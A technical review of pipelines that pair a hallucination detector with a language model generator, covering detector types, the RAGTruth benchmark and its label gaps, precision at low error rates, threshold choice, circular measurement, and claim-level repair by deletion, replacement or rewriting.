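# Pairing a hallucination detector with a generator: detection, mitigation and measurement compared with single-stage methods

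## What the pipelines do and what they are compared with

Language models sometimes hallucinate, meaning they produce statements that are false or not supported by the documents they are given. One common remedy pairs the model that writes the answers (the generator) with a component that looks for hallucinations in them (the detector). The detector can be another language model, a small classifier, or a rule that compares several answers to the same question. Its output can be used to repair an answer, choose between answers, or train a model, or it can be reported only as a measurement.

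*FastDC* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a paper on running such pipelines faster, gives the example of a user who asks about a museum in Rome. The generator writes that the museum first opened in 1997 and is in the city centre. Alongside this answer, it writes ten more to the same question. The detector then scores the original answer. The score rises when the other ten differ from it in meaning, and when the generator gave its own words a low probability. If the score is below a threshold, the user gets the original answer. If it is above, the model writes questions that would test the answer, and a search step fetches relevant passages. The model goes through the passages in order and revises the answer wherever one calls for a change. In the example, a passage that the generator did not have when it wrote the answer gives the year as 1998, so the model corrects the year and leaves the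 location unchanged.

The detector in this pipeline never reads the passage. If the generator had produced 1997 all eleven times, the score would have been close to zero and the wrong year would have gone to the user unchanged. Other detectors do compare the answer with a source. Microsoft's Azure service has a groundedness check of this kind, and Li and colleagues mention that it comes with an optional correction feature.

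### Unsupported and false

"Hallucination" can mean output that the source does not support or output that is factually wrong, and a detector for one can miss the other. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the history of the term. In machine translation, it meant output unrelated to the source sentence. Summarization researchers then applied it to anything in a summary that the document does not support, even if it is true. Much current work uses it to mean a fluent statement that is factually wrong.

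*Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, 2026) gives a good example of how an answer can be fully supported by its source but false, or true but unsupported. A passage names the previous holder of some office, and the question is who holds it today. A detector that compares answers with the passage will pass the outdated name, which the passage supports, and flag the correct one, which it doesn't. A detector that checks answers against the world will do the reverse. So a system can appear to make very few errors under one kind of detector while still making many that the other kind would flag.

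Unsupported statements either contradict the source, such as a date of 1997 where the source has 1998, or add something that isn't in it. Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, give an example of the second kind. Asked who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*, a model names the right author but adds that she completed the manuscript in 1797, a date that appears nowhere in the reference text. The date may well be right, and whether it counts as a hallucination depends entirely on the rule being applied.

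People who build systems on company documents usually have reason to want the strict rule. *RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a customer who asks whether a subscription plan includes priority email support. The answer has to come from the current policy document, not from what the model learned in training about similar plans. Yu, Zhang and colleagues therefore count any claim that the retrieved text does not support as a fault, even if it is true, and an auditor can verify the verdict by reading the text. Liu and colleagues instead ask each evaluator to state a reference (a document, a database, the world at large) and a policy for conflicts between sources. They count an answer as hallucinated if at least one of its claims is false by that standard, and they label a claim that the reference leaves open "unknown" rather than false. Two studies that use different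 definitions can therefore report different hallucination rates for the same answers, even if both count correctly.

The strict rule fits most naturally with retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search step fetches passages relevant to the question and the generator writes its answer with those passages in its prompt. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) proposed the method in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* to combine what a model has stored in its parameters with external text. The retrieved passages give the detector a specific text to compare the answer with. They may contain errors, however, and a source-based detector will accept a wrong date if the generator copied it faithfully from a passage.

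### Four jobs for a detector

A flag on an answer does the reader no good until something acts on it. Detectors in the literature do four jobs.

- **Trigger a repair.** The detector flags an answer, or one claim in it, and another step deletes the claim, replaces it, rewrites it or starts the answer afresh. The museum pipeline works this way.
- **Choose among candidates.** One or more generators write several answers, and the system delivers the one that the detector scores best. Nobody edits any text. Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAGTruth*, tried this with two answers from two different models. One rule picked the answer with fewer flagged passages. A stricter rule accepted only an answer with no flagged passage at all, which for some questions left nothing to deliver.
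- **Supply a training signal.** The detector scores answers while the generator is still in training, and the scores decide how the generator's parameters change.
- **Measure the result.** The detector runs over the answers of two systems, or of one system before and after some change, and the difference in flagged answers becomes the reported gain.

*Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026) uses "mitigation" only for work on an existing answer and calls changes to data or training "prevention". Others use "mitigation" more broadly. Alansari and Luqman, for example, also include training. In the broader usage, a mitigated model is a generator with either kind of method applied.

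A detector's scores can be used in fine-tuning or preference training. Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as answers that the detector passed. Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, with one marked as better, and the detector can do the marking. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known method of preference training, DPO, which raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one without first training a separate model to predict scores.

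In reinforcement learning, the generator writes answers, a scoring function gives each one a numerical reward, and training makes high-reward answers more likely. The usual objective also subtracts a penalty for drifting from the starting model, partly because, as Rafailov and colleagues explain, a learned reward is accurate only on text like the text it was trained on. A detector used as the reward has the same weakness.

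### Single-stage systems

The natural comparison for a pipeline is a single-stage system, which generates its answer in one pass without running a separate detector. Ordinary chatbots work this way, as do RAG systems that retrieve once and write once.

A generator that learned from a detector and now runs without it is also single-stage, though less obviously. The developer uses the detector during training, and the user gets an answer in one pass. Comparing a pipeline with a single-stage method may therefore test whether a detector is more useful during training or at answering time, rather than whether it is useful at all. The two uses require quite different amounts of computation. The museum pipeline generates ten extra answers for every question, though it can stop some of them early, and each flagged answer requires further calls to write search questions, check passages and edit.

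Two other comparison methods use a detector when answering but do not repair the answer. Reranking, the second job in the list above, generates several answers and keeps the best. Independent verification passes each claim to a component that did not generate it, which checks the claim against evidence and reports the result.

The choice of baseline can determine whether a pipeline appears to help. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) describes a five-stage pipeline whose generator first answers from memory, with no guideline text in its prompt. The pipeline retrieves guideline text only later, when it checks and fixes individual claims. The researchers chose this design so that hallucinations would occur naturally and they could study how to correct them, and it suits that purpose. But any improvement over the first answer includes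 whatever the guideline text contributes by itself. A single-stage system with the same text in its prompt from the start would be harder to beat, and is probably the more relevant baseline for someone deciding what to build.

### RAGTruth

Several of the studies in this area rest on one set of human labels. Niu and colleagues built RAGTruth from 2,965 prompts, each with source material, and collected one answer per prompt from each of six models, 17,790 answers in all. The prompts cover three tasks:

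- 989 everyday questions, each with three retrieved passages;
- 1,033 requests to describe a restaurant or nightlife business from structured data and customer reviews;
- 943 news articles to summarize.

The generators were GPT-3.5, GPT-4, three sizes of Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, all of them 2023 models and long superseded.

Two annotators read each answer independently and marked the exact words that the source did not support. They agreed 91.8% of the time on whole answers and 78.8% of the time on the marked passages, or spans, and a third reviewer examined the cases where they differed considerably. Each span is also labelled as either a conflict with the source or a baseless addition, and as either evident or subtle. In one example, a review praises a restaurant's "amazing happy hour", and the model's description adds that it runs daily from 4 to 7 pm. In another, a recipe calls for onions,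 and the model's version calls for cooked onions.

RAGTruth follows the strict rule and counts true but unsupported statements as hallucinations. The annotators gave these spans, which make up 13.5% of the total, an extra tag, so researchers with a looser definition can exclude them. Another 11.5% are tagged because models treated an empty field in the restaurant data as a "no".

According to *CORTEX* (2026), a paper on token-level detection, RAGTruth is the only public RAG benchmark with human-marked spans fine enough for that purpose. That explains why it is popular, but it has two weaknesses that matter for any score computed from it.

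The labels are incomplete. Yu and colleagues report that when two annotators independently re-annotated a subset of 408 answers, the number of marked spans rose from 86 to 865. Their own re-annotation of the test answers found 1.68 times as many hallucination cases as the original labels. When a detector catches an error that the labels missed, the scoring counts it as a false alarm and lowers the detector's score.

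Hallucination rates also differ widely between tasks. Annotators found hallucinations in 68.6% of the business descriptions but only 29.1% of the answers to everyday questions. A detector could get part of its score just by recognising the format of the business descriptions, and *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) warns that such surface features may correlate with the label.

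### Recall, false alarms and precision

Three ratios describe how often a detector is right, and they are easier to tell apart with real counts. In *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026) ran a detector on the 2,700 answers in RAGTruth's test split and compared its flags with the human labels.

| | Detector flags the answer | Detector passes the answer | Total |
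|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators found a hallucination | 740 | 203 | 943 |
| Annotators found none | 176 | 1,581 | 1,757 |
| Total | 916 | 1,784 | 2,700 |

The detector flags 740 of the 943 hallucinations, a recall of 78.5%. It also flags 176 of the 1,757 sound answers, a false alarm rate of 10.0%. Of the 916 answers it flags, 740 contain a hallucination, a precision of 80.8%.

Precision depends on how common hallucinations are, and this catches people out. Write r for recall, f for the false alarm rate and p for the share of answers that contain a hallucination. Then

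precision = r·p / (r·p + f·(1 − p)).

In the table, p is about 35%. If the same detector is paired with a better generator that hallucinates in 5% of its answers, and r and f stay fixed, precision drops to about 29%. The detector is no worse than before, but roughly seven in ten of the answers it flags are now sound, so a repair step that acts on every flag will mostly work on answers that don't need repair.

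The table counts whole answers, so an answer with one invented date counts the same as an answer with six. Counting by claim or by span gives different figures for the same detector, so a recall figure is hard to interpret without its unit.

### One detector, two jobs

Suppose the detector in the table both triggers the repairs and measures how well they worked, and the repair step repeats until the detector passes every answer. The measured hallucination rate then falls from 34% (916 of 2,700 answers) to zero. But by the annotators' labels, at least 203 answers are still faulty, because the detector passed them at the start and they were never repaired.

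The true result could be much worse than that. If the repairs only reworded the 740 faulty answers until the detector stopped flagging them, all 943 faulty answers would still be faulty, and the measured rate would still be zero. The 176 false alarms also inflate the measured improvement, because each one counts as a fault before the repair and as a corrected fault after it.

Selection and training both make the detector's missed hallucinations a bigger problem. With enough candidates, a hallucination of a kind that the detector cannot recognise will eventually get the best score. Training on the detector's output pushes the generator towards whatever the detector passes, including the hallucinations it misses.

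When one detector both triggers repairs and picks among the results, its errors compound, but a held-out evaluator (a person or a detector with no part in producing the answers) can still find them. If the detector that helps produce the answers also measures them, its errors do not show up in the reported figure at all. *DoGMaTiQ* (2026), a paper on automatic evaluation, notes that this circular measurement can also arise by accident, without reusing the same detector, through a shared underlying model or merely a similar prompt.

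## Choosing a detector and testing it on the generator's own answers

Most detectors compare the answer with a source text, some use the generator's internal activations, and the one in the museum example compares several answers with each other. These inputs determine which errors a detector can catch. How often it catches them also depends on the answers it checks, and a benchmark score often doesn't predict this rate well.

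### How the main kinds work

*LettuceDetect* (Kovács and Recski, 2025) is a typical token-level classifier. It is based on ModernBERT, an encoder, which is a language model that reads a text as a whole and does not write any. It takes the source passages, the question and the answer as one sequence of up to 4,096 tokens (words or pieces of words). It then gives each token of the answer a probability of being unsupported and joins neighbouring tokens above 0.5 into a flagged span. Kovács and Recski trained it on RAGTruth's human-marked spans.

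Entailment checkers such as MiniCheck and AlignScore test whether an answer follows from its source. The software splits the answer into sentences, and a model scores how well the source supports each one. Given the right passage, such a checker would flag the whole sentence about the museum, because it can't separate the wrong year from the right location.

A generative language model can also act as the detector, giving its findings as text. Niu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 13B on RAGTruth to write out the unsupported passages of an answer. FAVA, a fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, works similarly but was trained on synthetic errors. Lynx-70B, a larger fine-tuned model, returns a pass or fail for the whole answer, with its reasoning.

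A prompted judge is a general language model that is given instructions instead of special training. The prompt contains the answer, the source if there is one, and a definition of hallucination, and the model returns spans or a verdict. Decision models are a recent and much cheaper variant that choose between fixed labels and return a probability for each, without writing any text.

Probes need access to the generator's internals. The generator produces a vector of activations for each token at every layer, and the probe, a small classifier, turns the vector from one layer into a probability of hallucination. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025), the probe scores every token, and each entity, such as a name, receives the highest score among its tokens. In the training data, an entity was labeled as hallucinated if the evidence did not support it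 or was insufficient to decide.

The table lists what each kind requires and what it tends to miss. The last row is the kind in the museum example.

| Kind | Needed for each answer | Needed beforehand | Tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-level encoder | Source text | Answers with marked spans | Errors copied from the source; anything beyond the length limit |
| Entailment checker | Source text | Nothing, if ready-made | Which part of a sentence is wrong; sentences that depend on the one before |
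| Fine-tuned language model | Source text | Marked spans or verdicts | Errors copied from the source; kinds of error absent from its training data |
| Prompted judge | Source text, or the judge's own knowledge | A precise definition | Subtle departures from the source |
| Probe | The generator's activations | Labelled answers, ideally from the same generator | Errors that leave no recognisable trace in the activations |
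| Consistency check | Several extra answers | Nothing | Errors that the generator repeats every time |

### Recent comparisons

*SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, 2026) converted 6,461 human-labelled outputs from six datasets into one format and ran seven detectors on them. The outputs include summaries, translations, biographies, descriptions of structured data, and answers to questions with and without a source. Where a task had no source, the benchmark supplies text that GPT-5 retrieved.

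The scores below are span-level F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. FaithBench is a second set of human-labelled summaries, written by ten models. PsiloQA is an encoder like LettuceDetect, but it was trained on synthetic data.

| Detector | Average of six tasks | RAGTruth summaries | FaithBench summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B, fine-tuned on RAGTruth | 0.518 | 0.835 | 0.323 |
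| GPT-5-mini, prompted, with reasoning | 0.498 | 0.541 | 0.387 |
| LettuceDetect (large) | 0.482 | 0.695 | 0.307 |
| FAVA | 0.381 | 0.761 | 0.310 |
| PsiloQA | 0.239 | 0.053 | 0.225 |

The fine-tuned Llama model has the best average because it scores well on the tasks it was trained on. On summaries from another dataset, its score drops by more than half and falls below GPT-5-mini's. RAGTruth also supplies about 41% of the benchmark, which favours both detectors trained on it. GPT-5-mini's scores vary least between tasks, and it has the best sentence-level average (0.691, against 0.638 for LettuceDetect and 0.632 for MiniCheck). Two of the three tasks where it leads at span level use evidence that GPT-5 retrieved, which may have helped it.

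The high RAGTruth scores need careful interpretation because Huang and Lane average F1 over answers. An answer with no marked error apparently scores 1 if the detector flags nothing and 0 if it flags anything. RAGTruth's annotators found nothing wrong in about 71% of the answers to everyday questions, so a detector that never flags anything would score around 0.7 on them. LettuceDetect scores 0.833 on these answers, but only 0.644 in Kovács and Recski's own test, which measures the overlap between flagged and marked characters. PsiloQA scores 0.072. About 96% of its training examples contained hallucinations, and it flags nearly everything.

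Detectors can also do poorly on unfamiliar formats. AlignScore had a precision of 0.247 and a recall of 0.429 on descriptions of structured data, probably because it wasn't trained on such data. Among prompted judges, reasoning before the verdict made the largest difference. It raised the score of the small model Qwen3-4B from 0.298 to 0.442, mostly because the model flagged fewer sound answers.

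GPT-5-mini's flags overlapped at least partly with 7,542 of the 10,066 spans that humans had marked. Huang and Lane had GPT-5.4 sort the 2,524 spans that GPT-5-mini missed, and it judged 64% of them to be annotators' mistakes. No expert checked the sorting, so the figure is rough. RAGTruth's annotators also overlooked many real errors, so benchmark labels seem to contain both false positives and false negatives.

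A prompted model that reasons is probably the safest first choice for a builder with no labelled data. A small fine-tuned classifier can beat it on answers that closely resemble the classifier's training data.

Two detectors with the same overall score can make very different errors. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) compared five decision models with the general model GPT-6 Sol on 9,852 items covering five types of error. Its main measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of hallucinated answers flagged and the share of sound answers passed. On RAGTruth's test answers, GPT-6 Sol and the decision models pplx and jev all scored between 82.5% and 82.7%. But pplx missed 31.5% of the hallucinated answers and wrongly flagged 3.2% of the sound ones, while GPT-6 Sol missed 5.9% and wrongly flagged 28.8%. The RAGTruth run cost about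 9 cents with pplx and 11 dollars with GPT-6 Sol.

The cheap models did worse on other kinds of error. The best decision model scored 71.1% at judging whether an answer had followed its instructions, compared with 78.9% for GPT-6 Sol.

A decision model's probabilities can help decide which answers need a second opinion. Liu, Xue and colleagues built a cascade in which the strongest decision model passes its least confident cases to a second model. On RAGTruth, this raised balanced accuracy to 84.6%, about two points above any single judge. They chose the share of cases to pass on using the same items they scored, but a cross-validated version lost at most about half a point. However, high confidence alone is not a reliable sign that a decision is correct. GPT-6 Sol reported at least 90% confidence in 88% of its decisions, and those decisions included 69% of its errors.

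In *Does the Ranking Hold?*, Mittal and Mittal (2026) tested whether a detector that does well with one small generator also does well with another. They ran four detectors on Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 3B, both compressed to 4 bits as they would be on a phone, using 200 trivia questions for each model. One detector used the model's token probabilities, and the other three compared the answer with five more samples. The scores are AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen hallucinated answer above a randomly chosen non-hallucinated one, so random guessing scores 0.5.

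The ranking of the four detectors nearly reversed between Llama and Qwen. Semantic entropy, which groups the sampled answers by meaning and measures how widely they spread across the groups, came last on Llama (0.691) and first on Qwen (0.892). A count of overlapping words came first on Llama (0.836) and third on Qwen (0.873). This evidence is weak because Llama answered only 12 questions correctly and Qwen only 5, and the confidence intervals overlap heavily. Ranking four detectors at random would produce a reversal at least this strong one time in six.

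On another dataset, TruthfulQA, all four detectors scored close to chance because the automatic labels were themselves close to random. The labels marked about 60% of the answers as correct, though models of this size usually answer fewer than 30% correctly.

### Away from the training data

Probes have the worst record when the data change. *ReDeEP*, a detector that reads attention and activations, had an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.75 on RAGTruth answers from Llama 2 7B. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* compares this with the 0.71 scored by a rule that flags every business description and nothing else. Within single tasks, ReDeEP's token-level version scored 0.64 on questions, 0.58 on summaries and 0.40 on business descriptions, so most of its overall score came from telling the tasks apart.

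The same study trained simple probes on RAGTruth and tested them on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset. Logistic regression on activations fell from 0.80 to 0.51, and no method scored above 0.56 overall.

Some benchmarks make detectors look better than they are. Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, found that four of six popular test sets put both the correct and the hallucinated answer in the prompt. On one of them, HaluEval, a comparison of word frequencies scored 0.98 without using any activations. They then tested 22 detection methods on sets without this flaw. On 500 RAGTruth answers, every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57, and none was significantly better than chance. Supervised probes scored up to 0.91 on HaluBench, a set of questions from several domains. So a probe can do well on one dataset and score close to chance on another, even when neither has this flaw.

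A detector can score much lower on new questions even when the generator stays the same. *Readable but Not Controllable* (2026) describes a detector for the medical model BioMistral-7B that scored 0.954 on the set of research questions it was trained on, 0.737 on a related set, and 0.499 on medical exam questions.

Replacing the generator hurts a probe even more. In *CHORD*, Deng, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on one model's activations and tested them on another's, where they scored 0.47 to 0.52. Different models encode the same content in different directions of their activation space, so a pattern that indicates hallucination in one model need not indicate it in another. Features based on the relations between tokens transferred better, scoring 0.62 to 0.67. Semantic entropy, which needs no training, scored about 0.75.

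Detectors sometimes transfer successfully. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) trained a detector on trivia questions, using a model's responses to small perturbations, and ran it unchanged on reading comprehension. It averaged 0.72 over three models and reached 0.85 on one of them. A detector that reads only text also transfers more easily to a new generator, because its input keeps the same form. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) trained such a detector only on mathematical answers from GPT-4o-mini, and it remained effective on answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and Qwen2.5-7B. These results are a reason to test a detector on new data before discarding it, but they don't show that an untested one will work.

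### When hallucinations are rare

Even if a detector's error rates carry over perfectly to the generator's own answers, its precision drops when hallucinations are rare. With a recall of 0.80 and a false alarm rate of 0.10, close to those of the detector that Mulakkayala and colleagues ran on RAGTruth, precision is 81% when 35% of answers contain hallucinations and 14% when 2% do. In the 2% case, out of 1,000 answers, the detector flags 16 of the 20 that contain hallucinations and 98 that don't.

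The next table applies the same arithmetic to the error rates that Liu, Xue and colleagues measured on RAGTruth.

| Detector | Recall | False alarm rate | Precision if 35% of answers are bad | Precision if 2% are bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 80% | 10% | 81% | 14% |
| pplx | 68.5% | 3.2% | 92% | 30% |
| jev | 79.4% | 14.4% | 75% | 10% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 94.1% | 28.8% | 64% | 6% |

When the generator rarely makes errors, the detector's false alarm rate matters far more than it appears to on a benchmark where a third or half of the answers are bad.

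In *HalluPeer*, Lin, Yao and colleagues (2026) had a language model insert errors into human-written reviews of scientific papers and fine-tuned Qwen3-32B to find them. When trained on reviews from one conference and tested on reviews from another, the detector had a precision of 0.87 and a recall of 0.85. Two experts then read 1,161 genuine reviews from the second conference and found that 20 (1.7%) contained an unsupported or incorrect statement about the paper. The detector flagged all 20 but also flagged 252 sound reviews, so its precision on genuine reviews was only 0.07.

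Most of that fall in precision comes from errors being rarer in the genuine reviews. The figures from the synthetic test imply that about half of its reviews contained an error and that the detector wrongly flagged around 13% of the rest. If only 1.7% had contained an error, the detector's same error rates would have given a precision of about 10%. The false alarm rate was also higher on the genuine reviews, at 22%. Lin and colleagues found that some false alarms occur when reviewers quote exaggerated claims from the paper and the detector attributes the exaggeration to the reviewer.

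A prompted Claude Opus 4.7 caught 17 of the 20 errors with 3 false alarms, a precision of 85%. The fine-tuned detector caught all 20 but raised 252 false alarms. That gap in false alarms is too large to be chance, though the gap in errors caught could easily be, since there were only 20 errors in total. The fine-tuned detector is still useful as a first screen, since it reduces 1,161 reviews to 272 for someone else to check.

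In *MAM-AI*, Ren (2026) dealt with false alarms by adding a second model. MAM-AI is an Android app that answers clinical questions for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar from stored medical guidelines. Ren tested how well candidate generators keep to those guidelines by giving each one the right passages for 2,989 questions and checking the answers with Lynx-70B. GPT-5 then classified every answer that Lynx failed as a contradiction, an unsupported addition, an omission, a refusal or unclear. Only contradictions and unsupported additions counted as hallucinations.

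Ren puts Lynx's precision at 0.36 to 0.57, depending on the generator and prompt, although the published breakdown of its flags implies higher figures, from 0.47 upwards. Among the answers Lynx flagged from Gemma 4 with its original prompt, GPT-5 found 51 contradictions, 28 unsupported additions, 63 omissions and 27 refusals. The omissions and refusals may be unhelpful to a midwife, but they contain no invented information. By this count, Lynx wrongly flagged about 3% of the answers without hallucinations. Its precision was still below one half because only 2.6% of all the answers contained a hallucination.

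Rechecking the first detector's flags removes false alarms but can't find hallucinations it missed. Ren therefore had GPT-5 check 50 answers the detector had passed for each combination of generator and prompt, and scaled the result up to all the passed answers. The estimated hallucination rate rose from 2.6% to 19.1% for Gemma 4 with its original prompt, and from 0.97% to 96.0% for one version of the much larger Qwen3.5-397B.

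Ren rejects these estimates, arguing that long answers contain sound medical detail missing from the three passages supplied. That is a fair objection to using 96% as a measure of medical error. But the strict rule counts even true additions as hallucinations, so Lynx's recall remains unknown. The sample was also far too small. Each combination had roughly 2,800 passed answers, and only 50 were checked, so each fault found stood for about 56 in the total. That is close to the 79 hallucinations GPT-5 had confirmed among all of Lynx's flags for Gemma 4.

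### Setting the threshold

Most detectors produce a score, and someone has to decide how high it must be before the system acts. A default threshold of 0.5 gives equal weight to missed hallucinations and false alarms, which are seldom equally bad. In a medical app, a miss can injure a patient, while a false alarm may only add a few seconds of computing. False alarms matter more where a person has to review every flag or where a repair may damage a sound answer.

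Write M for the cost of a miss and F for the cost of a false alarm, and keep r, f and p for recall, the false alarm rate and the share of bad answers. The average cost per answer is

p·(1 − r)·M + (1 − p)·f·F.

A lower threshold raises both r and f, so it reduces the first term and increases the second. The best threshold gives the lowest sum on labelled answers.

If the scores are calibrated, meaning that 30% of the answers with a score of 0.3 are bad, you can calculate the threshold directly as F/(F + M) and flag every answer that scores above it. F is the weight given to a false alarm and M the weight given to a miss, so if a miss has nine times the weight of a false alarm, the threshold is 0.1. Liu, Xue and colleagues found that a decision model's overconfidence depends more on the dataset than on the model, so a threshold calculated this way still needs checking on the system's own answers.

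The formula can also help in choosing between detectors. Because pplx and GPT-6 Sol have nearly the same balanced accuracy on RAGTruth, the break-even point between them depends only on p, the share of bad answers. GPT-6 Sol is the better choice when a miss is more than (1 − p)/p times as harmful as a false alarm. That ratio is about 2 when 35% of answers are bad and 49 when 2% are.

### A test on the generator's own answers

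Published scores can help narrow the choice to two or three detectors. Choosing among them requires testing them on labelled answers from the generator, collected with the prompts, sources and users it will have in deployment.

1. Write down the definition of hallucination first, including what to do with true but unsupported statements, omissions and refusals. Ren had to drop one judge, gpt-oss-120b, from this task because it labelled refusals and omissions as hallucinations, although it had come closest to physicians' overall leniency in grading answers.

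2. Draw a random sample of answers and have people label them without seeing any detector's output, as the experts did with the genuine reviews in HalluPeer. What matters for recall is the number of bad answers in the sample. If there are 20 and the detector catches them all, its true recall could still be as low as about 83%.

3. If bad answers are rare, label extra flagged answers, but keep a large random sample of passed ones and weight the two groups by their real sizes. The detector in the worked example, with 2% bad answers, misses about one in every 220 that it passes. A check of 50 passed answers would usually find nothing.

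4. Calculate recall and the false alarm rate separately for each task, and report both. Overall agreement can be badly misleading. When Ren compared judges with physicians on whether answers met set criteria, a judge that always said "met" would have agreed with the physicians' consensus 85.2% of the time. The judge that Ren chose for that job managed 81.6%.

5. Run a trivial rule on the same answers, such as flagging everything from the task with the most errors. A detector that can't beat it has probably learned to recognise the task.

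6. Choose the threshold on one part of the sample and measure the error rates on the other. A threshold looks better than it is on the answers used to choose it.

7. Repeat the test whenever the generator changes. A probe will need new training data from the new model. A detector that reads text may carry over, but its precision drops if the new generator hallucinates less, and the errors that remain may be subtler. A new prompt can have a similar effect. Ren's revised prompt made Gemma 4 refuse less often, and among its flagged answers refusals fell from 27 to 7 while unsupported additions rose from 28 to 55. Retraining the detector calls for a new test too, since two training runs that differ only in their random seed can produce detectors with different error rates.

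## Repairing flagged answers: delete, replace, rewrite or regenerate

When a detector flags a whole answer, the system still has to find the faulty claim, compare it with a source, decide how to change it, and check the new text, because the repair can introduce new errors.

### From a flag to a finished answer

Mulakkayala and colleagues at Leiden University ran their detector on RAGTruth's 2,700 test answers and repaired the 916 it flagged. One flagged answer, a summary of a news story, includes the sentence "She was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison." The source supports the prison term but not the arrest date.

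Flagging whole answers first saves computation because only the flagged ones go on to the slower claim-by-claim review. The drawback is that no later stage checks the answers the detector passed. The pipeline in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* has no such filter and splits every answer into claims.

The Leiden pipeline splits answers by fixed rules, which left the arrest date and the prison term together in one claim. The cardiology pipeline instead prompts a language model to put a single fact in each claim, which would have separated the two. The model also marks claims about the individual patient, and the pipeline skips these because no guideline can confirm or refute them.

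Each remaining claim needs evidence, which a RAG system already has in its retrieved passages. The cardiology generator answers from memory, so its pipeline must search the guidelines for the five passages closest to each claim. The quality of this search limits what the verifier can catch. When the researchers restricted the search to the relevant guideline and section, the verifier caught 47 of 59 known hallucinations instead of 42, and slightly more of its refutations were right.

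The Leiden verifier, a prompted Qwen-2.5-32B, outputs "yes" or "no" to indicate whether the source supports a claim. The score is the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". Any claim that scores below 0.5 goes to repair, and the arrest claim scored 0.00. The cardiology verifier labels each claim "supported", "refuted" or "unverifiable", and the pipeline corrects only refuted claims. This rule is looser than RAGTruth's because an invented detail can stay in the answer if the retrieved passages don't mention it.

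It may help to hide the draft from the verifier. Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Correction Can Amplify Hallucinations*, studied models that describe images, audio and video. Given a picture of a wakeboarder with no boat in view, a model wrote that the tow rope was attached to a boat. A model that reads this caption while checking the picture may accept that there is a boat. Zhao and colleagues therefore have the model list the facts in the picture before it writes a caption, then compare the list with the caption. Chain-of-Verification, a method for text, similarly has the model answer its checking questions without seeing the draft. The benefit can be small. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, found that this kind of check raised recall from 55% to 59% on reasoning problems without increasing false alarms.

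Deleting the arrest claim also removes the prison term, even though that part was correct. Replacing the claim with the closest source text gives "She could be sentenced to 15 years in prison", and having a small language model rewrite it gives "She could face 15 years in prison."

Regeneration has the model write the answer again, which works much better when the model gets new information. Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning*, checked models' statements about chemical compounds against databases such as PubChem. When a check failed, they put the database value in the prompt and the model answered again, which corrected 80% to 97% of the errors caught, depending on the kind of fact. When they instead flagged answers because repeated samples disagreed, which gives the model no correct value to use, only 46% of the regenerated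 answers were right. When the models criticised and revised their own answers about formation energies, they corrected 35 wrong answers and made 55 correct ones wrong.

The model can also keep the correct beginning of an answer and regenerate the rest. Samanta and colleagues had models find the first wrong step in their reasoning and continue from just before it. The new attempt succeeded 2.7 times as often when the part they kept had no errors. The study used problems with definite answers, where a wrong step tends to spoil everything after it. This method would help less with a summary of separate facts.

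Repairing a single claim may not fix the conclusions that depend on it. In 52 tasks where the final answer depended on a formula or an energy value, Polat and colleagues found that correcting only that value did not improve accuracy, with 80% of final answers right compared with 83% without repair. Accuracy rose to 90% when the system also recalculated the final quantity from the verified value.

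The Leiden pipeline checks each new piece of text before accepting it. A simple rule rejects any number, date or name that doesn't appear in the source, and the verifier then scores the edited text. If a rewrite fails, the pipeline tries replacement, and if that fails too, it deletes the claim. The pipeline makes one pass over the answer. The cardiology pipeline splits and verifies the corrected answer again, for up to three rounds, stopping early if the verifier refutes nothing.

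### Deletion, replacement and rewriting compared

The Leiden experiment tested three versions of this repair on the same 916 answers, which contained 7,926 claims, 3,014 of which failed verification. The deletion version drops every failed claim. The replacement version tries to replace each failed claim with source text and deletes the claim if that doesn't work. The rewriting version tries a rewrite first, then source text, then deletion.

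| | Deletion | Replacement | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims rewritten | 0 | 0 | 913 |
| Claims replaced with source text | 0 | 766 | 459 |
| Claims deleted | 3,014 | 2,248 | 1,642 |
| Share of text kept | 64.3% | about 75% | 80.1% |

Even the rewriting version deleted more than half of the failed claims, because most attempts produced either no rewrite or one that failed the check. The experiment therefore compares deletion alone with deletion after one or two attempts to rewrite the claim.

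Three prompted judges from different model families then checked the original and repaired answers for hallucinations. The next table shows the share of answers in which each judge found at least one, and how much that share fell after repair.

| Judge | Before repair | Drop with deletion | Drop with replacement | Drop with rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 93.6% | 39.2 points | 31.7 points | 28.4 points |
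| Llama-3.1-70B | 91.4% | 26.1 points | 22.3 points | 20.9 points |
| Gemma-2-27B | 99.2% | 4.3 points | 2.8 points | 1.5 points |

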